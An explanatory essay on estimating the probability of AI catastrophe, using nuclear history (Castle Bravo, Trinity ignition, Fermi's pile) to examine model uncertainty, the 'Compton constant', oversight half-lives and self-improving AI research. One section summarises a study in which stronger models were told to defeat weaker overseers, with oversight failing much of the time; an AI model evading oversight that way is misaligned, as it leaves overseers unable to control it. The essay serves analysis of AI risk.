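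The forecasters had allowed for uncertainty by counting fallout over 12 hours instead of the usual 6, including smaller particles than before, and widening the danger sector by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. The forecast was still wrong because these changes adjusted the details of a model that left out most of the fallout.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) use Bravo to show that experts in a hard science can get a calculation wrong even when they know the stakes are high. They blame lithium-7, but they appear to be mistaken about that. The fallout forecast is a better example of what they call a model failure, because the forecasters applied sound physics to too simple a picture of the explosion. An argument can also fail because its basic theory is wrong or because someone makes an arithmetic mistake.

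Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. As Ord and colleagues point out, that is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. To get the overall chance, a reader also has to consider what happens if it is not. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(X|A) is the report's own figure, and P(not A) is the model uncertainty, the chance that the argument is wrong. P(X|not A) is a fallback estimate of how likely the catastrophe would be if we could learn nothing from the argument.

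Suppose the three in a million from the ignition story were a calculated risk rather than the limit Compton reportedly set. Suppose also that the argument behind it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and that the chance of disaster is 1% if it does.

- If the argument is sound: 0.000003 × 0.999 ≈ 3 in a million
- If the argument fails: 0.01 × 0.001 = 10 in a million

The total is about 13 in a million, and more than three quarters of it comes from the chance of a mistake. When scientists report that a disaster is impossible, as Bethe did with ignition, P(X|A) is zero, but P(X) can still be above zero.

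The formula matters most for the smallest estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, below 1 in 10⁴⁰. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that the calculation is wrong, combined with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster if it is, would add a risk of 1 in 10¹⁸, which is vastly larger.

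Ord and colleagues offer some rough evidence on how often arguments fail. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time. Neither rate applies directly to a physics calculation that several people have checked, but both make it hard to defend putting the chance of error at something like one in a billion.

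The fallback estimate is much harder to justify, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be for the collider. It also has a large effect on the answer. In the worked example, lowering the fallback from 1% to 0.1% gives a total of 4 in a million, while raising it to 10% gives 103 in a million. Anyone who uses the formula to argue that a risk is serious needs a reason for the fallback they choose.

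A second, independent argument can reduce the remaining risk. The collider's safety analysis argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. It also argued that if they didn't, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or others like them would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Bethe's point about the contents of stars gave similar support to the ignition calculation.

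### Doubt pulls both ways

The formula gives a weighted average of the original estimate and the fallback, so doubt about an argument always moves the answer towards the fallback. Almost any fallback will be higher than an original estimate close to zero and lower than one close to 100%. Ord and colleagues make this point, and explain that doubt raises the estimates in their paper only because they chose to write about very small risks.

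At the other end of the scale is the 90% that the physicist Max Tegmark has given for losing control of a superintelligent AI. Suppose someone has a p(doom) that high, but there is an even chance that the argument for it fails, and 10% would be a reasonable estimate without it. Then

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45 + 0.05 = 50%

The 50% chance is an invented figure, but AI has no theory as well tested as nuclear physics, so it is reasonable to allow far more doubt here than in the first example. It is reasonable to allow just as much doubt about arguments that AI is safe.

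More extreme estimates require even greater confidence. Yampolskiy's 99.99% leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of avoiding doom. If the chance of doom is 50% when his argument is wrong, the chance that it is wrong can be no higher than 1 in 5,000, which is lower than the error rate Ord and colleagues suggest for a single simple calculation. LeCun's estimate of effectively zero has the same problem. If his argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the chance of doom in that case is 10%, his estimate rises to about 1%.

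Estimates in the middle change much less. If there is a one in ten chance that the reasoning behind the safety leaders' median of 25% fails, the estimate falls to 23% with a fallback of 5% and rises to 28.5% with a fallback of 60%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment, describes the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster as "very far from tiny". For most of them, the correction is modest and could go either way. Someone whose estimate already allows for the chance of being wrong should not apply the correction again.

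If a person hears about Bravo and raises their p(doom) from 20% to 30% because experts make mistakes, the story has distorted their estimate. The fact that experts make mistakes is a reason to be less sure of 20%, but it is not by itself a reason to raise the estimate rather than lower it.

### Dangers that nobody has thought of

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who once worked at Los Alamos, draws a different lesson from Bravo in the talk *Which Future?* (2026). Nielsen contrasts the test with the ignition calculation and is glad that the physicists made their mistake about lithium-7 and not about nitrogen. Nielsen uses the term "Castle Bravo problem" to mean that nature contains dangerous possibilities which people understand only when it is too late. Other examples include asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

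Nielsen worries that a superintelligent AI would discover such dangers ten or a hundred times faster than people have, while society's defences would improve only as fast as its institutions. The worst discoveries would be "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity. Nielsen thinks it very likely that AI would find some, but gives no p(doom). This danger would remain even if every AI did exactly what its user asked, because some users would ask for weapons, or for knowledge that others could turn into weapons.

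That could be a good reason for someone to raise their p(doom) if they had been thinking only about AI systems escaping human control, but Bravo does little to support it. Everyone involved knew that the device was an enormously powerful bomb, and it surprised them by being two and a half times as powerful as they expected. This is very little evidence about whether there is a cheap way to kill everyone. If Bates and Chadwick are right, the lithium-7 reaction did not even cause the surprise. Most of the support for Nielsen's view has to come from elsewhere, such as what biologists know about engineered viruses, which the talk also discusses.

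### One test among many

Bravo is famous because it went wrong, so it cannot show how often weapons calculations go wrong. The other tests in the same series give a better idea. Nuclear Weapon Archive lists the yields in megatons that the designers predicted in January 1954 and their revised predictions after Bravo, with the expected range in brackets.

| Test | January prediction | Revised prediction | Actual yield |
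|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 (4–8) | none | 15 |
| Romeo | 4 (1.5–7) | 8 (1.5–15) | 11 |
| Koon | 1 (0.33–2.5) | 1.5 (0.33–4) | 0.11 |
| Union | 3–4 (1–6) | 5–10 (1–18) | 6.9 |
| Yankee | none for this device | 9.5 (7.5–15) | 13.5 |
| Nectar | 1.8 (1–2.5) | 2–3 (1–5) | 1.69 |

Four of the five yields predicted in January fell outside their predicted ranges, so Bravo was not an isolated error. The errors went in both directions, since Koon released only about a ninth of the energy its designers expected. After Bravo, the designers widened most of their ranges, and only Koon's yield fell outside its revised range.

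However, these designs were new and experimental, and the designers were trying to predict the most likely yield. The telegram that Kunkle and Ristvet cite suggests that the designers thought Bravo could exceed 8 megatons, the listed top of its range. Some predictions were accurate. Ivy Mike's designers expected 10 megatons, and it yielded 10.4.

A better comparison for claims about AI catastrophe would be other attempts to rule out a disaster. Before Ivy Mike, scientists considered whether the explosion might start an undersea landslide and a destructive tsunami, or throw up enough dust to cool the planet. They took precautions against a tsunami but judged it too unlikely to justify major changes to the test, and they found no appreciable chance of global cooling. Neither happened. Bravo's fallout forecast was another such attempt, and it failed. A handful of cases like these, which historians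 remember for different reasons, cannot give a reliable failure rate.

Whether an error changes the conclusion also depends on how large it is compared with the safety margin. If the 1946 ignition report had underestimated the rate at which nitrogen releases energy by a factor of 2.5, an error as large as Bravo's, its lowest safety factor would have fallen from 1.6 to below 1. But a fission bomb would still have supplied only about a hundred-millionth of the energy needed to heat enough air for ignition, so that argument would have survived the error.

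The Bravo planners had themselves relied too much on a single case, the earlier Ivy Mike test. Before Mike, they moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship because they had no experience of fallout from such a large explosion. Mike's fallout seemed to disappear, so they left the islanders at home for Bravo.

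## The Compton constant

The Compton constant is the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI, one that surpasses human intelligence in every respect. The physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT named it in 2025 after Arthur Compton, who reportedly said he would stop the atomic bomb project if the chance of destroying the Earth was above three in a million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) argues that better estimates of the constant would matter for policy, as Compton's estimate supposedly did for the Trinity test.

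In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark said that companies building superintelligence have to calculate the Compton constant, and that it is "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He thought that if several companies agreed on a figure, this would create the "political will" for international safety rules.

The Compton constant is the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligence if someone builds one. p(doom) also depends on whether anyone builds one and whether losing control leads to extinction. Suppose there is a 40% chance that someone builds a superintelligence, a 50% chance that humans then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that losing control leads to extinction. The Compton constant is 50%, but p(doom) is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%.

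Engels and colleagues consider a method of control in which people use a weak AI that they trust to supervise a somewhat stronger one, then use that one to supervise a stronger one still, and so on up to superintelligence. Every step has to work, so if there are three steps and each has a 90% chance of success, the whole chain has a 73% chance and the Compton constant is 27%.

### Repeated risk

Developers would probably not stop after one superintelligence. Engels and colleagues therefore also consider what happens if they take the same risk at regular intervals, and a single failure means losing control for good:

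P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

Here P(t) is the probability that humans are still in control after time *t*, *p* is the Compton constant, and *τ* is the time between one attempt and the next. The half-life is the time it takes for P(t) to fall to 50%:

half-life = τ × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

If *p* is 3%, the half-life is 0.693/0.0305, or about 23 periods. If *p* is three in a million, it is about 231,000 periods. The length of a period matters just as much. At 3%, the half-life is 23 years if developers take the risk once a year, but less than two years if they take it every month. Policy could therefore reduce the danger by having developers make attempts less often, as well as by making each attempt safer.

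It is easy to mistake a cumulative risk for a yearly one when using this formula. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where the average forecast in March 2026 implied roughly a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction or something close to it by 2100. That 3% covers 74 years, so if the risk continued at the same rate, the half-life would be 23 periods of 74 years, or about 1,700 years. Mistaking the 3% for a yearly risk would give a half-life of 23 years.

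The formula also treats every attempt as a new gamble with the same odds. Atmospheric ignition was a different kind of risk, because repeating the Trinity test could not have changed how nitrogen behaves. Doubts about controlling AI may be partly like the doubts about ignition. Suppose someone thinks an oversight method is equally likely to always work or to fail 6% of the time. The average failure rate is 3%, so the formula gives a 5% chance of still being in control after 100 attempts. The correct answer is about 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the method always works.

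That mistake exaggerates the danger, but the formula can also understate it. If each new AI is harder to supervise than the last, *p* will rise over time, and the half-life will be shorter than the first attempt suggests.

### Tegmark's 90%

According to The Guardian, Tegmark did calculations like Compton's and put the chance that a very advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence at 90%. The article doesn't explain how he reached this figure, and the paper he wrote with his students gives no value for the Compton constant. The paper notes that experts disagree widely, and that Hinton and the computing pioneer Alan Turing are among those who thought losing control was the likely outcome. Engels and colleagues leave the estimate to future work with more realistic tests.

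The paper's own figures come from simplified contests between weaker and stronger AI models. They imply that oversight would fail between 48% and 91% of the time at one particular gap in ability. Tegmark's 90% is near the top of this range, so if he took it from there, he chose the worst results.

The researchers told the stronger models to try to defeat the oversight, so the failure rates apply only to an AI that is trying to escape, and even 91% would not be the probability of losing control of a real superintelligence. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a superintelligence would try, and accepted a failure rate of 90%, would get a Compton constant of 45%. The failure rate might also be higher if a real superintelligence were much further ahead of its supervisors than the models in the contests were, or lower if developers had better methods by then. The paper is evidence that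 oversight of a stronger AI can easily fail, but it does not establish Tegmark's 90%, which he may have other reasons for believing.

None of these figures depends on nuclear history, and Engels and colleagues' equations and failure rates would be the same if the constant had another name. The comparison with Compton may make readers trust the 90% more than they should, because it suggests a calculation as well founded as those of nuclear physics. But the physicists who ruled out ignition never calculated a percentage, and AI has no counterpart to their argument. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* states the 90% as fact under its headline, without naming Tegmark there.

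### Compton's figure, ten times too high and nine times too low

Engels and colleagues call the story about Compton "apocryphal", which is a fair warning because the only evidence for the number is Buck's article. But they also get the number wrong, writing that Compton and colleagues estimated the probability of ignition at less than 3 in 100,000, which is ten times Buck's figure. The Guardian's article about their paper gives one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure and a ninetieth of the paper's.

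The Guardian's sentence is almost identical to one in a note Horgan added to his interview with Bethe in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, so the mistake probably started there. PC Gamer repeated the mistake and made another by writing that Compton had worked out the likelihood of "a nuclear bomb detonating in atmosphere", when detonating the bomb was the purpose of the test.

All of these versions also turn the limit Compton reportedly set into a risk he calculated. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper about the dangers of an AI race between states, distinguishes the two. In its account, Compton set the limit at three in a million, and calculations then suggested that the real risk was lower. The paper also calls the limit a "6σ" threshold, which is correct only by a manufacturing convention in which "six sigma" quality means 3.4 defects per million. In a normal distribution,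 the chance of a value more than six standard deviations above the mean is about one in a billion.

These mistakes don't affect anyone's estimate of the risk from AI, because no one worked out their estimate from Compton's figure. A p(doom) of 10% is about 3,300 times the highest version of that figure and 300,000 times the lowest.

### Trinity as an example of recklessness

Alex Zhao used the same episode to make a different point, warning that countries competing over AI might take "terribly excessive safety risks", as the Manhattan Project supposedly had with the Trinity test. The result could be the destruction of key infrastructure or the disempowerment of humanity. Zhao wrote this in a personal comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter in which 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing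 automated AI development. The Next Web reported on the letter in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

An online rebuttal accepted that physicists had raised the alarm about ignition. But it said the idea that Oppenheimer could promise only that the chances were "near zero" came more from Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* than from the historical record, and it rejected as entirely false the claim that the project ran the test without knowing whether everyone would die.

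The rebuttal is right about the physicists who did the calculation. But it relies mostly on their 1946 report, finished after the test, and includes little about what everyone else believed in July 1945. Zhao's version would be more accurate if it were only about Compton, who had not seen the calculations.

But Compton's own behaviour, if Buck reported it correctly, counts against Zhao's conclusion. He believed the United States was racing Nazi Germany to build the bomb, and he still refused to accept a risk above three in a million. This is weak evidence that people stay careful during an arms race, because the calculations favoured going ahead, so Compton never had to choose between his limit and the bomb. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents his limit as a standard that governments might abandon in an AI race. It warns that officials who fear falling behind could accept a risk of losing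 control of 10% or more, and compares this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

Zhao gave no probability, so we can't tell from the comment whether the Trinity story raised Zhao's own p(doom), but it could raise a reader's. Suppose a reader with a p(doom) of 10% believes Zhao's version and treats it as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, as in the earlier example about Soviet spies. Their odds go from 1 to 9 to 1.3 to 9, which is a probability of about 12.6%. The extra 2.6 percentage points would be a distortion, because they rest on a gamble that the physicists did not take. The reader might still have other good reasons to fear an arms race.

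The comments also give a rough idea of how often people at AI companies use nuclear comparisons to explain their worries. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces all 70 public comments as they stood on the day the letter came out, and three of them make such a comparison. One is Zhao's. In the other two, Leo Gao of OpenAI compared self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and Will Yager of Anthropic wrote that AI, like splitting the atom, could bring both great benefit and great risk. Other signatories mentioned electricity, seat belts and the treaty that protected the ozone layer. Most made no historical comparison, and none of the 70 stated a numerical p(doom).

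This sample is small and unusual. The letter was about the pace of AI development, and The Decoder pointed out that even its signatories disagreed with one another. But newspaper readers may think nuclear comparisons are more common than they are. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) highlighted two of the comments, Gao's and Zhao's, both of which made nuclear comparisons.

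### Holding AI to Compton's limit

The Compton story adds to the AI debate a demand that developers state a probability of catastrophe and a limit to compare it with. Critics can fairly object that a limit of three in a million makes almost any estimate for AI look intolerable. The safety leaders' median of 25% is more than 80,000 times the limit, and even an estimate of one in a thousand is more than 300 times the limit.

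Even a very good argument that AI is safe would probably not bring the estimated risk below Compton's limit of three in a million. If the chance of disaster is 1% when the argument is wrong, the chance that it is wrong has to be below 3 in 10,000 to meet that limit. Ord and colleagues' rough estimates of the error rate in published research are higher. The Trinity test might also have exceeded the limit if Compton had allowed for a mistake in the physics.

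Developers would also find it hard to show by experiment that they had met the limit. If a method of oversight never fails in *n* independent trials, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below three in a million, developers would need a million trials without a failure. They could run that many with weaker models, but would then have to show that the results also hold for a superintelligence, and the chance of a mistake in that argument could easily exceed three in a million.

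Nearly every estimate of AI risk exceeds Compton's limit, so the limit is of little use for judging how large the risk is. Someone who raises their p(doom) from 10% to 20% after hearing about it has confused how much risk is acceptable with how much risk there is. A person who has just read "three in a million" might also anchor on that number and give a lower p(doom) than they otherwise would.

People who use the comparison can reply that it is meant to show how much risk society usually accepts, which is a reasonable thing to compare. They can make this point without Compton. Engels and colleagues cite American safety standards that require fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a nuclear reactor's core. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the safety leaders' 25% is about 0.39% a year, or 39 times the reactor limit.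 Damage to a reactor core may not kill anyone, whereas their 25% is for human extinction or permanent disempowerment, so the limit for AI should, if anything, be stricter.

How strict it should be depends on what people stand to gain. *The Economics of p(doom)* asks how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. It treats this as a separate question from how likely doom is, for which it finds no historical precedents or even close analogies. A simple version of the planner's problem shows why the two are separate. If AI brings a gain *G* when things go well and a loss *L* when they don't, the project is worth the risk as long as *p* is below

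G / (G + L)

If the loss is nine times as large as the gain, the limit is 10%. A limit of three in a million means that the loss is about 333,000 times the gain. Two people can agree that p(doom) is 5% and still disagree about whether to build AI, because one cares more about future generations or expects less benefit from the technology.

Compton's decision was also simpler in one respect. He was considering whether a project should go ahead at all, while the head of one AI company may believe that its rivals would build superintelligence anyway. Someone who puts p(doom) at 10% and keeps working on AI might think that leaving would make little difference or make things worse. For that person, the number to compare with a limit is how much their own work adds to the risk, which could be far below 10% or even negative. The 10% is the right number for a government deciding whether to let all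 the companies continue.

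## Nuclear fission as a precedent for sudden progress

Some people have a high p(doom) partly because they expect AI to advance too suddenly for anyone to correct mistakes. They often support this expectation with two stories about nuclear fission. In one, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismisses atomic energy the day before Leo Szilard thinks of a way to release it. In the other, Enrico Fermi's experimental reactor does very little until his team adds one more layer of material, after which its radiation grows exponentially.

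### Rutherford's moonshine

In September 1933 Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, said in a speech that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". At the time, physicists could release energy by firing protons at lithium, but, as UnHerd explains, so few protons hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it produced.

The next day, while crossing a London street, Szilard thought of a way round this. If a neutron could break up a nucleus that then released two or more neutrons, those could break up further nuclei, and the reaction would sustain itself. He did not yet know of an element that would do this. Physicists discovered the fission of uranium in 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded less than seven years later.

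Fermi also doubted Leo Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* describes how the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about it. Fermi answered "Nuts!", and when Rabi pressed him, he put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". The account is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of superintelligent AI.

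One objection to such stories is that people remember Rutherford because he was wrong. Few people tell stories about the experts who correctly dismissed perpetual motion machines. If experts dismissed 1,000 proposed technologies and ten later worked, a historian could fill a book with those ten, even though the experts were right 99% of the time. Rutherford's view was also not the consensus. UnHerd points out that the eminent chemist Frederick Soddy disagreed with him, so a layperson in 1933 was in much the same position as one who now hears Hinton and LeCun disagree.

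Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from the story only that an expert's first intuition is a poor guide to drastic change. They reject the idea that every remote possibility is worth worrying about. Their conclusion is reasonable, but Fermi's 10% estimate is weak support for it. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single success does not show that his estimate was bad.

Expert dismissal of an idea is weaker evidence against it if experts also often dismiss ideas that succeed. Suppose they dismiss 90% of the ideas that fail and 30% of those that succeed. A dismissal then has a likelihood ratio of 1/3 and lowers a 10% estimate of an idea's chance of success to 3.6%. If experts instead dismiss 70% of the ideas that succeed, the ratio is 7/9 and the estimate falls only to 8%.

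The moonshine story is weak evidence that experts fairly often dismiss good ideas. Someone who cut their p(doom) from 10% to 3.6% because LeCun dismisses the danger might therefore raise it somewhat, but the story gives them no reason to go above 10%.

### How Fermi's pile worked

Yudkowsky told the story of Fermi's reactor during a 2008 online debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how abruptly AI might develop. As Yudkowsky (2008) recounts in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Fermi's team stacked layers of graphite and uranium in a court under the stands of a University of Chicago stadium. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons. Some leave the pile, and others split another nucleus. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. If a pile starts with *N₀* neutrons, the number after *n* generations is

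N = N₀ × kⁿ

With *k* at 0.9994, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to two or three after 10,000 generations. With *k* at 1.0006, they grow to about 400,000.

A pile with *k* below 1 still gives off some radiation, because uranium keeps supplying new neutrons. Each of these leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. This is why the neutron count rose and then levelled off each time Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing control rod a little further out. Once *k* reaches 1, the sum has no limit.

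Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach this point between its 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942, before the team pulled the rod out another twelve inches, he announced that this time the count would keep climbing. By Yudkowsky's account, which draws on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, *k* was 1.0006 and the count doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing by a factor of about 16,000.

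These figures are consistent only because some neutrons are released after a delay. Most neutrons emerge at the moment of fission, and in a graphite pile they cause the next fission within about a thousandth of a second. At *k* = 1.0006, the neutron count doubles in ln 2 / ln *k*, or about 1,155 generations. If all neutrons emerged immediately, the count would double every 1.2 seconds, too fast for people to control by moving rods by hand.

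But about 0.65% of the neutrons come from the decay of fission fragments, after an average delay of about 13 seconds. These delayed neutrons lengthen the average generation to 0.0065 × 13 + 0.001, or about 0.086 seconds, and the doubling time to about 100 seconds. A more exact calculation gives a doubling time closer to 80 seconds, so one of Yudkowsky's two figures is probably a little off, but they roughly agree.

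The delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while it needs them to continue. At *k* = 1.0006, the prompt neutrons, which are released at once, have a multiplication factor of 0.994. When *k* is above about 1.0065, they can sustain the reaction by themselves. At *k* = 1.02, the number of neutrons would double about twenty times a second.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the same supplement, notes that the pile had no concrete containment and stood in the middle of a major city. Yudkowsky and Soares say Chicago survived because Fermi understood the pile, knew about delayed neutrons beforehand, and stopped well short of the danger. They add that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood the pile.

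### What AI research would have to be like

For AI that improves AI, *k* would measure how much further improvement each improvement leads to. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact because a neutron does the same thing every time, but a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so AI would not grow at a smooth, calculable rate. Commenters on the essay noted that Fermi had a precise model that predicted when the pile would take off. Yudkowsky had no such model for AI, so one commenter concluded that the story made a sudden take-off plausible without showing how likely it was.

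The parallel holds only if AI systems do the research that makes better AI systems, and each improvement leads to others that are at least as large in total. This must hold as the easy ideas run out, and even if computing power for experiments grows no faster than before. For the change to be sudden, the cycle also has to be quick compared with the time people need to respond.

Suppose a 10-point improvement on some scale of AI ability speeds up research enough to bring another 8 points, those bring another 6.4, and so on. Here *k* is 0.8, and progress stops after a total of 50 points. If the first 10 points bring 12 more, *k* is 1.2, and progress continues until something lowers *k*. AI greatly speeds up research in both cases, but only the second resembles Fermi's pile after it went critical.

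### How large a jump the bomb was

The bomb was also an enormous jump in explosive power, which people easily confuse with the pile's behaviour at *k* = 1. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, separates the two. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT for its weight, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The jump was so large mainly because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, with no energy source in between. Chain reactions were not new, since ordinary explosives use them too. Grace sees no obvious counterpart to this energy gap in AI, and warns readers not to expect AI progress to be abrupt just because the bomb was.

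*Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, by the research group AI Impacts, puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, and at more than 3,000 years with other ways of drawing the trend.

Early atomic bombs did not clearly make explosive power cheaper. One cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while TNT itself had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough, since the TNT price excludes the rest of the bomb. It also does not account for the military importance of a single aircraft being able to destroy a city.

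Jumps this large are rare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) examined 38 technological trends for events that clearly broke a trend and brought at least a century's progress at once. It found ten, which affected 12 of the trends. They include an Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph and the first intercontinental missile (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 12 in 38 is a loose upper limit for technology in general. On average, a trend had one such jump every thousand years, or about a 1% chance per decade. Neither chess programs nor AlexNet, a neural network whose image-recognition results drew wide attention in 2012, showed a jump of even ten years' progress.

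Someone who takes the bomb as their only precedent for AI is relying on one of the most extreme cases of sudden progress on record. A comment on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argues that the case for a sudden jump was much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology, because physics allows only a few kinds of stored energy and the gap between chemical and nuclear energy is huge. Such jumps are rare, but AI could still progress rapidly without one, because a quantity that doubles every few months can transform the world while staying on trend.

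### From speed to p(doom)

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), co-written by the philosopher Will MacAskill, argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. Governments would then face a succession of hard-to-reverse decisions, for example over new weapons of mass destruction or AI-enabled autocracies. The deterrence proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* also stems from the fear that one state might suddenly pull ahead.

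The effect of speed on p(doom) is easiest to see by splitting the future into a fast case and a slow one:

p(doom) = P(fast) × P(doom|fast) + P(slow) × P(doom|slow)

The Forecasting Research Institute's two scenarios match this split. Its experts' median estimate of the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 10% in the fast scenario and 2% in the slow one. Someone who accepts both figures and gives the fast scenario a 20% chance gets a total of 3.6%. If they raise that 20% to 50% because of the story of the pile, the total becomes 6%. If they were certain that progress would be fast, the total would still be only 10%.

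The same change matters much more to someone who expects fast progress to be deadly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that AI would be likely to kill everyone if it took over its own improvement that quickly. For a person who puts the chance of doom at 80% if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow, moving from a 20% to a 50% chance of fast progress raises p(doom) from 24% to 45%. The example of uranium is not evidence for the 80%, and it justifies moving from 20% to 50% only if AI research has a *k* near or above 1.

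### Measurements from 2026

People no longer have to rely on the fission analogy to judge whether AI could progress suddenly, because AI now does a large part of AI research and several groups have tried to measure the effect. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that the company's Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised.

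According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. None of the work was fully autonomous, but Claude at least collaborated in over 90% of it. These ratings come from one company's models judging their own contribution. The share of tasks also doesn't measure the share of progress, since the tasks left to people may be the ones that limit its pace.

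METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying how fast its AI was progressing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index of AI capability have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

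In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling the rate of AI progress takes about ten times as much research labour. Part of AI progress comes from larger computers, so better algorithms have to arrive two to three times as fast to double the total rate. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because the easier discoveries have already been made. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

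In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist questions whether AI caused the acceleration. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much with research. That year OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trains to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's similar speedup in late 2025 might come from the same advance, adopted later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links a general acceleration to the reasoning models of 2024. METR's unpublished evidence may resolve this objection, but the public figures do not.

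Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, comes closest to asking whether *k* is above 1. Davidson asks whether better AI supplies enough extra research labour, whether that labour adds enough to total research effort when computing power is fixed, and whether the extra effort improves AI enough to start a stronger round of improvement. The METR report made Davidson much more confident about the first of these, somewhat more about the second and slightly more about the third. Davidson concludes that the outcome "still could go either way".

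A twofold speed-up fits both possibilities, since a pile with *k* at 0.5 also doubles the neutrons supplied to it and then levels off. A speed-up that kept growing while computing power grew at its old rate would be better evidence. Whether or not that happens, someone who has already revised their estimate in light of these measurements should not raise it again because of Fermi's pile.

Today's models could speed up research without being dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July 2026 models were low, although METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

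METR also tracks the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Its original chart showed this length doubling every four months. An update with much longer tasks found some abilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A constant *k* above 1 would produce steady doubling, but growing investment could too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

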